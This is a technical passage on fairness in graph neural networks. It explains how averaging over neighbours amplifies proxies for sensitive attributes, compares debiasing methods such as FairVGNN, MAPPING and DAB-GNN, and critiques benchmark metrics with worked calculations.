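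With χ = 0.9 and d = 15, the multiplier is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so a feature with a separation D of 0.2 has a separation of 0.64 after averaging. If the feature's values follow a bell curve in each region, the AUC for predicting region is Φ(D/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Averaging therefore raises the AUC from 0.56 to 0.67 and the Pearson correlation with region from 0.10 to 0.30.

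Averaging shrinks the gap between the two groups from 0.2 to 0.16, but the attribute becomes easier to predict from the feature because the spread within each group falls much faster, from 1 to 0.25. Wang and colleagues' theorem covers only the gap, and they conclude from it that lower homophily reduces bias. But averaging multiplies the gap by 2χ − 1, which is never more than 1, so the gap alone can't explain why message passing would ever make an attribute easier to predict.

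Kariotakis and Konar bound the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities by the sum of two terms, one for the gap between the group means and one for the spread within groups. Averaging shrinks both terms but may not make the predictions fairer, because both terms also grow with the classifier's weights. Multiplying the weights by four restores the original spread and results in a gap of 0.64.

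Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, derived a general condition for amplification. They measure bias by an upper bound on the mutual information between the features and the sensitive attribute. This bound is guaranteed to rise if the square of the factor that shrinks the gap between the groups, multiplied by the number of values averaged in the less connected group, is greater than 1. For two groups of equal size, with homophily χ and d neighbours per node, the condition is (2χ − 1)²(d + 1) > 1. With 15 neighbours, it holds when homophily is above 0.625, and more neighbours lower this threshold. In their simulated graphs, higher homophily, more links, more nodes and more equal group sizes generally led to more amplification.

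Strong avoidance between groups also reveals the attribute. At χ = 0.1 the multiplier is −3.2, so the averaged feature points to the wrong region, and a probe only has to reverse its prediction.

### Where the formula overstates the effect

The derivation relies on these assumptions:

- Within a region, the people in an average have independent feature values.
- Links depend on region but not on the feature itself.
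- Everyone has the same number of neighbours and the same homophily.
- The feature has the same spread in both regions.

On Pokec-z, where users average 26 friends and 95% of links are within a region, the formula gives a multiplier of 4.7. Dai and Wang's MLP predicted region from the profiles alone with an AUC of 0.69, which corresponds to a separation of 0.70. Multiplying that separation by 4.7 would raise the AUC to 0.99, but their GCN reached only 0.80, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.7.

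Friends who resemble each other in more than region could account for the shortfall. If any two values in the average have a correlation of r within a region, the multiplier becomes

$$(2\chi-1)\sqrt{\frac{d+1}{1+d\,r}}$$

A correlation of 0.25 would be enough to reduce 4.7 to 1.7. Other causes are possible, including the small number of labels available to train the GCN.

The mismatch is larger on Credit. With 96 neighbours per person and a homophily of 0.96, the formula gives a multiplier of 9, yet the correlations barely changed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the high homophily, because averaging changes nothing if linked people have identical features. This explanation makes sense if homophily means similar features. Links in Credit join people with similar payment patterns, so neighbours have nearly the same values and averaging them removes little noise. If linked people were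 similar only in age, averaging would remove more noise and strengthen the correlations.

Unequal groups can also lower the multiplier. If a and b are the two groups' shares of same-group neighbours, the multiplier becomes a + b − 1 instead of 2χ − 1. When 97% of the majority's neighbours but only 50% of the minority's are from their own group, the multiplier is 0.47, even though the graph's overall homophily is high.

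Homophily varies between individuals too. A northerner with as many southern friends as northern ones gets an average close to zero, which reveals little, while the region of someone whose friends all live nearby is easy to infer. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) proves in a simplified model that people with the same true label but different sensitive attributes can be treated differently when their level of local homophily is rare in the training data. Lu and colleagues add that a same-group link matters more if many paths run through it, as they do near hubs and in triangles of mutual friends.

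### Why nearly clean embeddings can leak again

The same formula applies to embeddings. Suppose adversarial training has reduced the separation in one coordinate to 0.1. A probe on that coordinate has an AUC of 0.53, which an audit with a few hundred test users can't distinguish from guessing. If an attacker averages each user's embedding with those of 15 friends, and χ is 0.9, the separation rises to 0.32 and the AUC to 0.59. With Pokec-z's friendships, the AUC would reach 0.63.

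To keep the averaged AUC at 0.53 on Pokec-z, the adversary would have to reduce each user's own AUC to 0.506. By the sampling error formula given earlier, an audit would need about 37,000 test users, more than half of the dataset, to detect a leak that small.

Engineering choices can bring the attribute back without any attacker. A company might feed its cleaned embeddings into another GNN as features, or apply the adversary only to an early round of message passing. In both cases, the next round of averaging strengthens any trace of the attribute the adversary missed.

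These figures are probably too high for a GNN's final embeddings. Two friends' embeddings already include each other's features and those of shared friends, so their errors are correlated and further averaging removes less noise.

The encoder's design also affects how strongly the attribute returns. *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding the average of the neighbours' vectors to a node's own widens a predictor's margin in favour of the true attribute. The proof assumes that links within groups are more common than links between them and that the predictor already beats guessing. Because the sum weights a person's own value as much as all the neighbours' combined, the noise in that value remains. With χ = 0.9 and d = 15, the separation grows by a factor of only 1.7, and it can at most double, however many neighbours there are.

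### How links leak without a proxy

If a feature has the same average in both groups, D is zero and the formula gives zero after averaging, but the links can still create a difference between the groups. *EDITS* (2021) simulated two cases. Passing unbiased features along biased links gave the two groups different distributions, while passing biased features along unbiased links made the groups more alike.

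Suppose half the people in each region ski, independently of who their friends are. Northerners have 3 friends each and southerners have 15. Averaging each person's value with their friends' values leaves the mean at 0.5 in both regions, but a northerner's value averages 4 people and a southerner's averages 16, so the standard deviation is twice as large among northerners. A classifier that predicts positive for values above 0.7 selects 31% of northerners (those with at least 3 skiers among 4 people) and 4% of southerners (at least 12 among 16). ΔSP is 27 points, although skiing is not a proxy for region.

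Because the averages are equal, only a nonlinear probe would find this leak.

### When the label reveals the attribute

Suppose that 60% of northerners and 30% of southerners belong to the positive class, and the embedding contains only a perfect prediction of the class. An attacker who guesses "north" for everyone in the positive class and "south" for everyone else has an advantage of 0.3 and a balanced accuracy of 65%, even if the features and links contribute no other information about region.

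By Smola and Smola's identity, if both groups have the same true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, the advantage in guessing a person's group from the prediction is the difference in base rates multiplied by t − f. Weaker predictions therefore leak less, because t − f is smaller. In Qian and colleagues' sports data, anyone who knows which sport a player plays can guess the player's race with a balanced accuracy of about 92%.

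Friends' labels strengthen the leak. In the example with rates of 60% and 30%, one person's label predicts region with an AUC of 0.65. If an attacker averages the labels of that person and 15 friends, and 90% of those people live in the same region, the AUC rises to about 0.92. This is again an upper estimate, because it assumes that friends' labels are independent once region is known. But the leak remains even if the adversary removes everything except the label.

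A larger λ therefore can't remove this part of the leak without making the predictions worse. Parikh and colleagues train a probe within each true label, which helps identify the cause. If this probe can't predict the attribute but an ordinary probe can, the leak comes from the label. If both can, proxies or links also contribute.

### Biased features against biased links

Song and Palanisamy tried to compare features and links directly in *MAPPING*. They generated data for 2,500 people with two binary sensitive attributes, which they call major and minor, and six other features. They made biased and cleaned versions of both the features and the links, trained a GCN on each of the four combinations, and averaged the results over ten runs.

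In the biased version, three of the features depend on one attribute and three on the other. Its links join people almost entirely within two blocks of 500 and 2,000 people, which partly match the sensitive groups. In the cleaned version, everyone's features come from the same distribution, and the links depend on random positions in space.

Distance correlation measures the dependence between two sets of variables. It is high when pairs of people who are far apart on one set also tend to be far apart on the other. It ranges from 0 to 100%, and its true value is zero only if the two sets are independent. In the biased data, deleting the two sensitive attributes from the features lowered the distance correlation between the features and those attributes from 72.76% to 72.68%.

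The table shows the results after training. The third column is the distance correlation between the predictions and the two attributes together.

| Features | Links | Distance correlation (%) | ΔSP, minor attribute (points) | ΔSP, major attribute (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 12.6 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Cleaned | Biased | 17.0 | 11.9 | 35.9 |
| Biased | Cleaned | 26.8 | 29.2 | 15.4 |
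| Biased | Biased | 27.5 | 11.6 | 35.8 |

Compared with clean data, biased features raised the distance correlation by 14.2 points and biased links raised it by 4.4 (4.41 in the paper's table, 4.14 in its text). Song and Palanisamy conclude that most of the bias comes from features, and that links and message passing mainly amplify it. In their attribute-inference attack, where the attacker knew the attributes of between 0.3% and 20% of people, biased features also helped the attacker more than biased links did.

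Whether biased links or biased features have the larger effect depends on the measure. For the major attribute, biased links raised ΔSP by 25 points and biased features raised it by 5. For the minor attribute, biased features raised ΔSP more than biased links did, and adding biased links to biased features cut ΔSP from 29.2 to 11.6.

The data's design also makes the attribute leak more through features than through links. On the most revealing features, the groups' averages are 20 to 24 standard deviations apart, so a single feature identifies almost everyone's group. That explains why deleting the attributes changed so little. It also leaves nothing for averaging over neighbours to amplify. Adding biased links to biased features raised the distance correlation by only 0.7 points, which is within the error. Proxies in real data are usually much weaker, and averaging can strengthen weak proxies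 most.

Even with clean features and links, the predictions had a distance correlation of 12.6% with the attributes. Song and Palanisamy see this as some support for the view that message passing exacerbates hidden bias. Labels that correlate with the attributes could also produce this correlation.

### Which source dominates in real graphs

*Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2025) measured how far apart the two groups' distributions are in five real datasets, first in the raw features and then after a GNN has processed them.

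| Dataset | Links within a group | Distance in the features | Distance after a GNN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 73% | 4.148 | 5.898 | 1.4 |
| Bail | 54% | 0.953 | 1.098 | 1.2 |
| Credit | 96% | 2.463 | 4.451 | 1.8 |
| Pokec-n | 96% | 0.142 | 0.248 | 1.7 |
| Pokec-z | 95% | 0.009 | 0.179 | 20 |

The distance grew in all five datasets, but by very different factors. The groups' features already differed considerably on NBA, while on Pokec-z the groups hardly differed until the GNN combined the features with the friendships, which is the reverse of the ranking in the synthetic data. Lee and colleagues also conclude that the dominant source of bias differs between datasets.

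The table gives evidence of where differences between groups arise, but it doesn't measure how much a probe would find. Pokec-z has the smallest distance after a GNN, yet its embeddings reveal region.

In German, Credit and Bail, three of the most common benchmarks, researchers built the links by joining people with similar records, so the links already contain information from the features. If an engineer deletes a column that helped to determine the links, the links still contain some of its information. In Pokec and NBA, by contrast, people formed the links themselves, through Pokec friendships and players' Twitter connections.

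Song and Palanisamy repeated their attack on the German dataset, using all four combinations of original and cleaned features and links. The attacker did almost as well with the cleaned links as with the original ones. But their method had removed only a small share of the links, so the result doesn't show how much an attacker learns from the links as a whole.

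## Repairs and alternatives, and how to compare them

A sensitive attribute can leak back into the embeddings through features, links, the two combined, or the label. Most repairs block one or two of these routes, so how well they work depends on which routes leak in a particular dataset. Most of the researchers below judge their repairs by ΔSP and ΔEO, not by probing the embeddings.

### Masking features: FairVGNN

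After testing which columns to delete from the German credit data, Wang and colleagues built FairVGNN to choose them automatically. It learns a probability of keeping each feature column. In each training round, it draws ten random masks, deletes the masked columns, and runs the GNN on each version of the data. An adversary tries to predict gender from the embeddings, and training adjusts the probabilities to push the adversary's output towards one half. Because the adversary sees embeddings after message passing, the masks can remove a column that becomes a proxy for gender only after the GNN has averaged it.

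FairVGNN also limits how much the encoder can rely on suspicious columns. If the masks keep a column with probability p, no first-layer weight on that column may exceed ε·p in absolute value. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.09 for a column kept 90% of the time and 0.02 for one kept 20% of the time.

On the German data with a GCN, ΔSP was 35.2 for the plain model and 7.7 with an adversary but neither masks nor weight limits. It was 5.6 with the limits alone, 3.2 with the masks alone and 0.8 with both. The same complete model had a ΔSP of 1.7 in the main comparison, so the last few points of the reduction are within the noise. On Credit, ΔSP fell from 12.9 to 5.0, with an error of 5.2, and on Bail it fell only from 7.4 to 6.5.

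Wang and colleagues prove that ΔSP is zero at the exact optimum of the adversarial game, a guarantee with the same gaps between theory and practice as the earlier ones. They also prove that the weight limits cap the distance between the two groups' average embeddings. The cap doesn't protect against a probe, which can scale up a small difference unless noise from other columns hides it. Wang and colleagues didn't train a probe on the finished embeddings.

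### Cleaning the data first: MAPPING

Song and Palanisamy's *MAPPING* cleans the graph before anyone trains a GNN on it, so several teams could use the same cleaned data. It has four steps:

1. Delete the sensitive columns and any feature with a very high distance correlation with them. Also delete features that are related to the attribute and contribute little to the main task.
2. Multiply each remaining column by a learned weight. Training keeps the columns close to the originals, lowers their distance covariance with the attribute, and works against an adversary that predicts the attribute from them.
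3. Give every link a weight, and train a GNN on the main task with a penalty on the distance covariance between its predictions and the attribute.
4. Delete the links whose weights end up below a threshold.

Like distance correlation, distance covariance is zero only when the variables are independent, so an exact zero in step 2 would protect each record, taken on its own, against every probe. But it also shrinks when a column is multiplied by a small number, and a probe can reverse that scaling. Step 2 therefore removes information only from columns whose weight reaches exactly zero. Step 3 constrains the predictions of one GNN, not the embeddings of GNNs that other teams train later.

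With a GCN on German, ΔSP fell from 31.4 to 4.5 and accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.8%. ΔSP was 25.7 without the feature steps and 5.9 without the link steps, so nearly all of the reduction came from cleaning the features. ΔSP fell from 9.3 to 2.8 on Bail and from 9.0 to 1.4 on Credit, and accuracy rose slightly on both.

Song and Palanisamy attacked only one real dataset, German, and reported the results as curves. The attacker was a one-round GCN that had the features, links, labels and the gender of 0.3% to 20% of clients. Cleaning the links made little difference, whether or not the features were clean. In a second test with two attributes, the attacker inferred age about equally well from the original data and from every cleaned version. The paper's figure of a 10% drop in attack accuracy comes from synthetic data. In their later Taipan experiments, an attacker still correctly inferred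 about half of the complete Pokec-z profiles on graphs that MAPPING had cleaned.

### Changing the neighbours: Fair-ICD

Fair-ICD, a method by Wo and colleagues, targets the links by replacing same-group friends with similar people from the other group. On Pokec-n, it cut the number of users with no neighbour from the other region from 46,134 to 8,183. The average user has 16.5 neighbours, and the number from the other region rose from 0.73 to 8.13. According to the amplification formula from the previous section, this should reduce the multiplier on a proxy from about 3.8 to 0.3.

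However, the formula assumes that the new neighbours are typical of their region, whereas Fair-ICD chooses the person whose features are closest to those of the friend it replaces. If it swaps a northern skier for a southern skier, the average for skiing doesn't change, so it reveals as much about region as before. The swap therefore balances the regions among a user's neighbours far more than it balances the neighbours' features.

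The final encoder also appears to pass messages over the original links, after a small network adds an estimate of the balanced neighbourhood to each user's features. This message passing would then amplify any region signal left in the features, as before.

The gap in predictions (ΔSP) fell from 3.7 to 1.4 with a GIN and from 3.1 to 1.2 with GraphSAGE, and accuracy rose slightly with both. But FairVGNN's gap with GraphSAGE was slightly smaller, at 1.1. The tests also cover only one dataset and include no probe, so a team that uses this repair should test it with a probe on neighbours' embeddings.

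### Separating the sources: DAB-GNN

Lee and colleagues argue that bias from features, from links and from their combination needs separate treatment. Their DAB-GNN computes three embeddings for each node:

- **Features.** A GNN passes messages between people with similar records, ignoring the real links.
- **Links.** Another GNN uses the real links but starts from random vectors instead of the records.
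- **Combination.** A small network mixes the two embeddings, and the program then subtracts both of them from the result.

DAB-GNN uses one penalty to push its three embeddings apart and another to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the groups within each embedding. The classifier receives all three embeddings side by side. The method doesn't train an adversary to predict the attribute.

With a three-layer GCN as the baseline, ΔSP on Pokec-z fell from 10.9 to 0.67 and accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.6%. Leaving out the combined embedding raised ΔSP to 4.8, more than leaving out the feature embedding (3.6) or the link embedding (1.9). That fits the earlier finding that the groups on Pokec-z hardly differ until a GNN combines the features with the friendships. Lee and colleagues report no error estimates for these figures, so the order of these three effects could be partly due to chance.

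The penalty treats each embedding separately, so even if it works perfectly, the embeddings together can still reveal the sensitive attribute. If the feature embedding recorded whether a user skis and the link embedding held the skiing bit from the earlier example, each would be independent of region, but together they would reveal it. A penalty on the joined embedding would catch this. A small Wasserstein distance also limits only classifiers whose output changes smoothly with the embedding. Lee and colleagues report no test with a probe.

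### Learning from an estimated bias-free graph

Wang and colleagues, who probed embeddings on Pokec, offer an alternative to the adversary. They assume that users' regions redirect some of the links the network would otherwise have. Their method estimates how much region changed the chance of each kind of link and weights the training loss to cancel the change.

On Pokec-z, 95.3% of links join users in the same region by Lee and colleagues' count, compared with 54% of all pairs of users. If region is the only attribute to consider, the weights are

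$$w_{\text{same}} = \frac{0.54}{0.953} \approx 0.57, \qquad w_{\text{different}} = \frac{0.46}{0.047} \approx 9.8$$

Each cross-region friendship counts about 17 times as much as a friendship within a region. Friendships within regions then make up 54% of the total weight, as they would if users made friends without regard to region. But the cross-region friendships, fewer than one in twenty, now carry nearly half the weight, so training depends heavily on them.

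Wang and colleagues prove that, under their model of how the links formed, the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on the bias-free graph. Because the proof covers only the loss, it doesn't guarantee that the embeddings are independent of region. A GNN trained this way still averages over the observed friendships and uses profiles that contain proxies.

They also tried a penalty that makes the model's average score for a pair of users the same whether or not it takes their sensitive attributes into account. The table shows, in per cent, how accurately a logistic regression recovered region.

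| Data and model | No repair | Adversaries | Weighted links | Score penalty | Weights and penalty | Random embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z, attention network | 82.0 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 76.6 | 63.6 | 49.7 |
| Pokec-n, node2vec | 86.9 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 69.8 | 63.5 | 49.9 |

Combining the weights and the penalty left much less leakage than the adversaries did. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because that method removed one attribute at a time while the adversaries had to remove region, gender and age together. The probe's score of about 64% is also still well above the score for random embeddings. If it is a balanced accuracy, some classifier on the repaired embeddings would have a ΔSP of at least 27 points. The test used only a linear probe on each user's own embedding, so a stronger probe, or one that also used friends' embeddings, might find more leakage.

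### Removing what a linear model can find

If a designer already has finished embeddings, a single formula can remove the attribute's linear trace without further training. Let u be the direction from one group's average embedding to the other's, scaled to length 1. The repaired embedding is

$$z' = z - (u \cdot z)\,u$$

Both groups then have the same average embedding, and a linear probe trained with cross-entropy does no better than guessing. More refined versions choose the correction that changes the embeddings least.

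The guarantee covers only linear probes. In the four-cluster example, both groups already have the same average, so the formula changes nothing and a small neural network still separates them perfectly.

The repair also needs the sensitive attribute to be known for many users. Suppose the embedding has 128 independent coordinates, and region shifts the average by 0.7 standard deviations in one direction. If region is known for 200 users, the estimate of that direction is mostly noise, and the repair reduces the separation only to about 0.65 standard deviations. If it were known for all 67,797 users in Pokec-z, the separation would fall to about 0.09.

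Palowitch and Perozzi's metadata-orthogonal training applies a similar constraint while learning the embeddings. It learns one set of vectors from the attribute and another from the links, and keeps the second set orthogonal to the first. In the simplest case, the attribute's vectors are two columns that mark who belongs to each group. Orthogonality then makes every embedding coordinate sum to zero within each group, so the two groups have the same average embedding. Differences in spread remain, and they matter in graphs because averaging over different numbers of friends creates them.

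### A bound from above: the privacy funnel

An adversary gives only a lower bound on leakage. Variational methods such as the Graph Privacy Funnel instead work with an upper bound, while trying to keep as much other information as possible. Let x be everything the encoder reads about a node, and let the encoder add random noise, so that z is a random function of x. A standard bound is then

$$I(z;s) \;\le\; \text{KL}\big(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big) + L_{\text{rec}} - H(x \mid s)$$

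I is mutual information, and KL measures how far a node's embedding distribution lies from a fixed reference q, averaged over nodes. L_rec is the loss of a second network that reconstructs x from z and s. The last term, the uncertainty about x once s is known, doesn't depend on the encoder, so training lowers the first two. Because the second network receives s as input, the embedding doesn't need to encode s.

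An upper bound on the leak holds against every probe on that embedding, including ones nobody has tried. For two equal groups, the attacker's advantage is at most √(2I), where I is the leak in nats, so with a leak of 0.02 nats no attacker can exceed 60% balanced accuracy. A designer can lower the bound but usually can't calculate it, because H(x | s) is unknown for real profiles and friendships, so the designer still needs an audit. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who also has friends' embeddings.

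### When everyone gets good credit

A classifier that predicts good credit for everyone does well on most measures in a typical results table. The full German dataset has 700 clients with good credit and 300 with bad credit. On a test set with the same proportions, this classifier would have 70% accuracy, an F1 of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 82.4%, and zero ΔSP and ΔEO. FairVGNN reports 70.16% accuracy, an F1 of 82.14% and a ΔSP of 1.71.

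The FairVGNN paper describes its split only as the default, so the proportions in its test set need checking. Every accuracy it reports for German is a multiple of 0.08 percentage points, which is consistent with averaging five runs on 250 test clients. *MAPPING* uses the same earlier split. In its test with two attributes, a plain GIN had an accuracy of 70.04 ± 0.1 and an F1 of 81.98. If 70% of the test clients have good credit, nine runs that predicted good credit for every client and one ordinary run would give about those figures.

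The number of bad-credit clients that a model catches can also be estimated without knowing the proportions. If E is the number of errors and TP the number of good-credit clients whom the model labels correctly, then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E), so

$$TP = \frac{F1 \cdot E}{2(1 - F1)}$$

FairVGNN makes about 74.6 errors on 250 clients, so it labels about 175.4 correctly. About 171.5 of those are true positives (clients with good credit), so it correctly identifies only about 4 clients with bad credit. The table repeats this calculation for all the GCN results. Its last column is approximate because it comes from averages over five runs. NIFTY trains on altered copies of the graph, including copies with the sensitive attribute flipped, and EDITS cleans the features and links before training.

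| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | ΔSP | ΔEO | Bad-credit clients caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 73.4 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 35.2 | 25.2 | 28 |
| NIFTY | 69.9 | 81.4 | 68.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 10 |
| EDITS | 71.6 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 22 |
| FairGNN | 69.7 | 82.0 | 67.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 1 |
| FairVGNN | 70.2 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Good credit for everyone | 70.0 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

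If 75 of the 250 clients have bad credit, FairVGNN approves about 95% of them, so its small gaps on German are weak evidence that it treats men and women alike. EDITS has a slightly larger gap than FairGNN but catches far more bad risks. By the same estimate, MAPPING catches about 18 bad risks with a ΔSP of 4.5.

FairVGNN's AUC of 72.4 shows that its scores still rank clients by risk, so the near-constant answers come from where the cut-off falls. If a bank raised the cut-off to approve fewer people, the gap in approval rates could reappear. Suppose four men score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four women score 0.75, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves everyone and ΔSP is zero. With a cut-off of 0.7, it approves three men and one woman, and ΔSP is 50 points.

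### False positives on the Credit data

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *FairGSE* on the larger Credit dataset, where 78% of the labels are positive. They re-ran several fair GNNs and also reported the false-positive rate, the share of people in the negative class who get a positive prediction. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

| Method | ΔSP | False-positive rate |
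|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 14.6 | 46.0 |
| EDITS | 11.5 | 42.7 |
| FairGSE | 5.1 | 41.5 |
| FairVGNN | 3.1 | 90.7 |
| DAB-GNN | 1.6 | 78.4 |
| FairSIN | 0.5 | 99.8 |

Every method Ye and colleagues tested with a ΔSP below 5 had a false-positive rate above 70%. FairSIN gave nearly everyone a positive prediction, yet its accuracy of 77.9% was higher than the plain GCN's 75.7%, so limiting the loss of accuracy doesn't prevent this failure. Ye and colleagues describe the positive predictions as defaulters. That is probably backwards, since the positive class is about 78% of card holders and it is unlikely that so many default. If the labels are reversed, FairSIN would approve nearly all the defaulters rather than reject nearly all the customers.

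Their own method, FairGSE, adjusts link weights to spread them more evenly within each group and favour links between groups. It also trains the embeddings to stay close to those from the original graph. Of the methods in the table, it has the best combination of a smaller gap and a normal false-positive rate. The 39% lower false-positive rate reported in the abstract matches the comparison with FairVGNN on Pokec-n (18.5% against 30.4%), though FairGP had 19.0% in the same comparison.

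FairGSE's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than its results. The paper bounds ΔSP by √(2(Hmax − H)), where H is an entropy that measures how evenly the links are spread. By the paper's definitions, H cannot exceed log₂ n for n people, but the stated Hmax is log₂ n plus the entropy of the group sizes. With Pokec-z's 65–35 split, that extra term is 0.93 bits, so the bound is never below 137 points and places no limit on ΔSP, which cannot exceed 100 points anyway. Ye and colleagues also do not report testing whether a probe can recover the attribute.

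### The same method in different studies

A low ΔSP in one paper may not carry over to another. The table shows ΔSP on Pokec-n from three studies that ran some of the same methods with a GCN.

| Method | Lee and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Wo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 7.90 | 1.68 | 3.75 |
| FairGNN | 3.28 | 2.45 | 3.29 |
| FairVGNN | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.69 |
| FairSIN | 2.40 | 1.06 | not tested |
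| DAB-GNN | 0.71 | 1.96 | not tested |
| FairGSE | not tested | 0.90 | not tested |
| Fair-ICD | not tested | not tested | 0.67 |

In each study, the new method has the smallest gap. The plain GCN's gap varies more than fourfold between studies, so a percentage reduction depends heavily on the baseline. In Ye and colleagues' runs, FairGNN and DAB-GNN had larger gaps than the plain GCN, though the differences are within the errors. Some of the variation comes from the number of layers, since Lee and colleagues' three-layer GCN had a gap of 17.2. A larger share probably comes from the rule for choosing which version of a model to report, which tripled one method's ΔSP in Qian and colleagues' test.

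A fair comparison would use the same splits, seeds and selection rule for every method, and vary each method's trade-off weight. It would also include a constant classifier and report false-positive rates, the gaps at several cut-offs, and the results of running the same probes on every method's embeddings.

### Which repair for which audit result

Wang and colleagues tested the estimated bias-free graph with a linear probe, but the studies of FairVGNN, Fair-ICD, DAB-GNN and FairGSE report no probe of the final embeddings. The matches below are therefore based mainly on how each repair works.

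| Audit result | Repair to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on the raw features does almost as well as one on the embeddings | Mask features, as in FairVGNN or MAPPING's first step | Whether other columns become proxies after message passing |
| Features reveal little, but a GNN trained on them and the links reveals much more | Weight the links or change the neighbours | A probe with friends' embeddings, against one with links only |
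| A linear probe succeeds, and a neural network does no better | Linear erasure, if the attribute is known for many people | A linear probe on people whose attributes didn't enter the formula |
| A linear probe fails, but a neural network succeeds | A stronger adversary or a variational bound | Several kinds of non-linear probe |
| An ordinary probe succeeds, but one within each true label fails | None that keeps the predictions equally accurate | Who needs access to the embeddings |
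| Probes succeed, but ΔSP is near zero | None if only these decisions matter, otherwise repair the embeddings before sharing them | ΔSP at other cut-offs |
| ΔSP is near zero, and so is the number of negative predictions | A smaller fairness weight or a different cut-off | False-positive rate in each group |

If the leak comes from the label, a designer can equalise the decisions by setting a separate cut-off for each group, where the law allows it. This increases errors, as described earlier, and doesn't remove the leak from the embeddings, so they should not be released.
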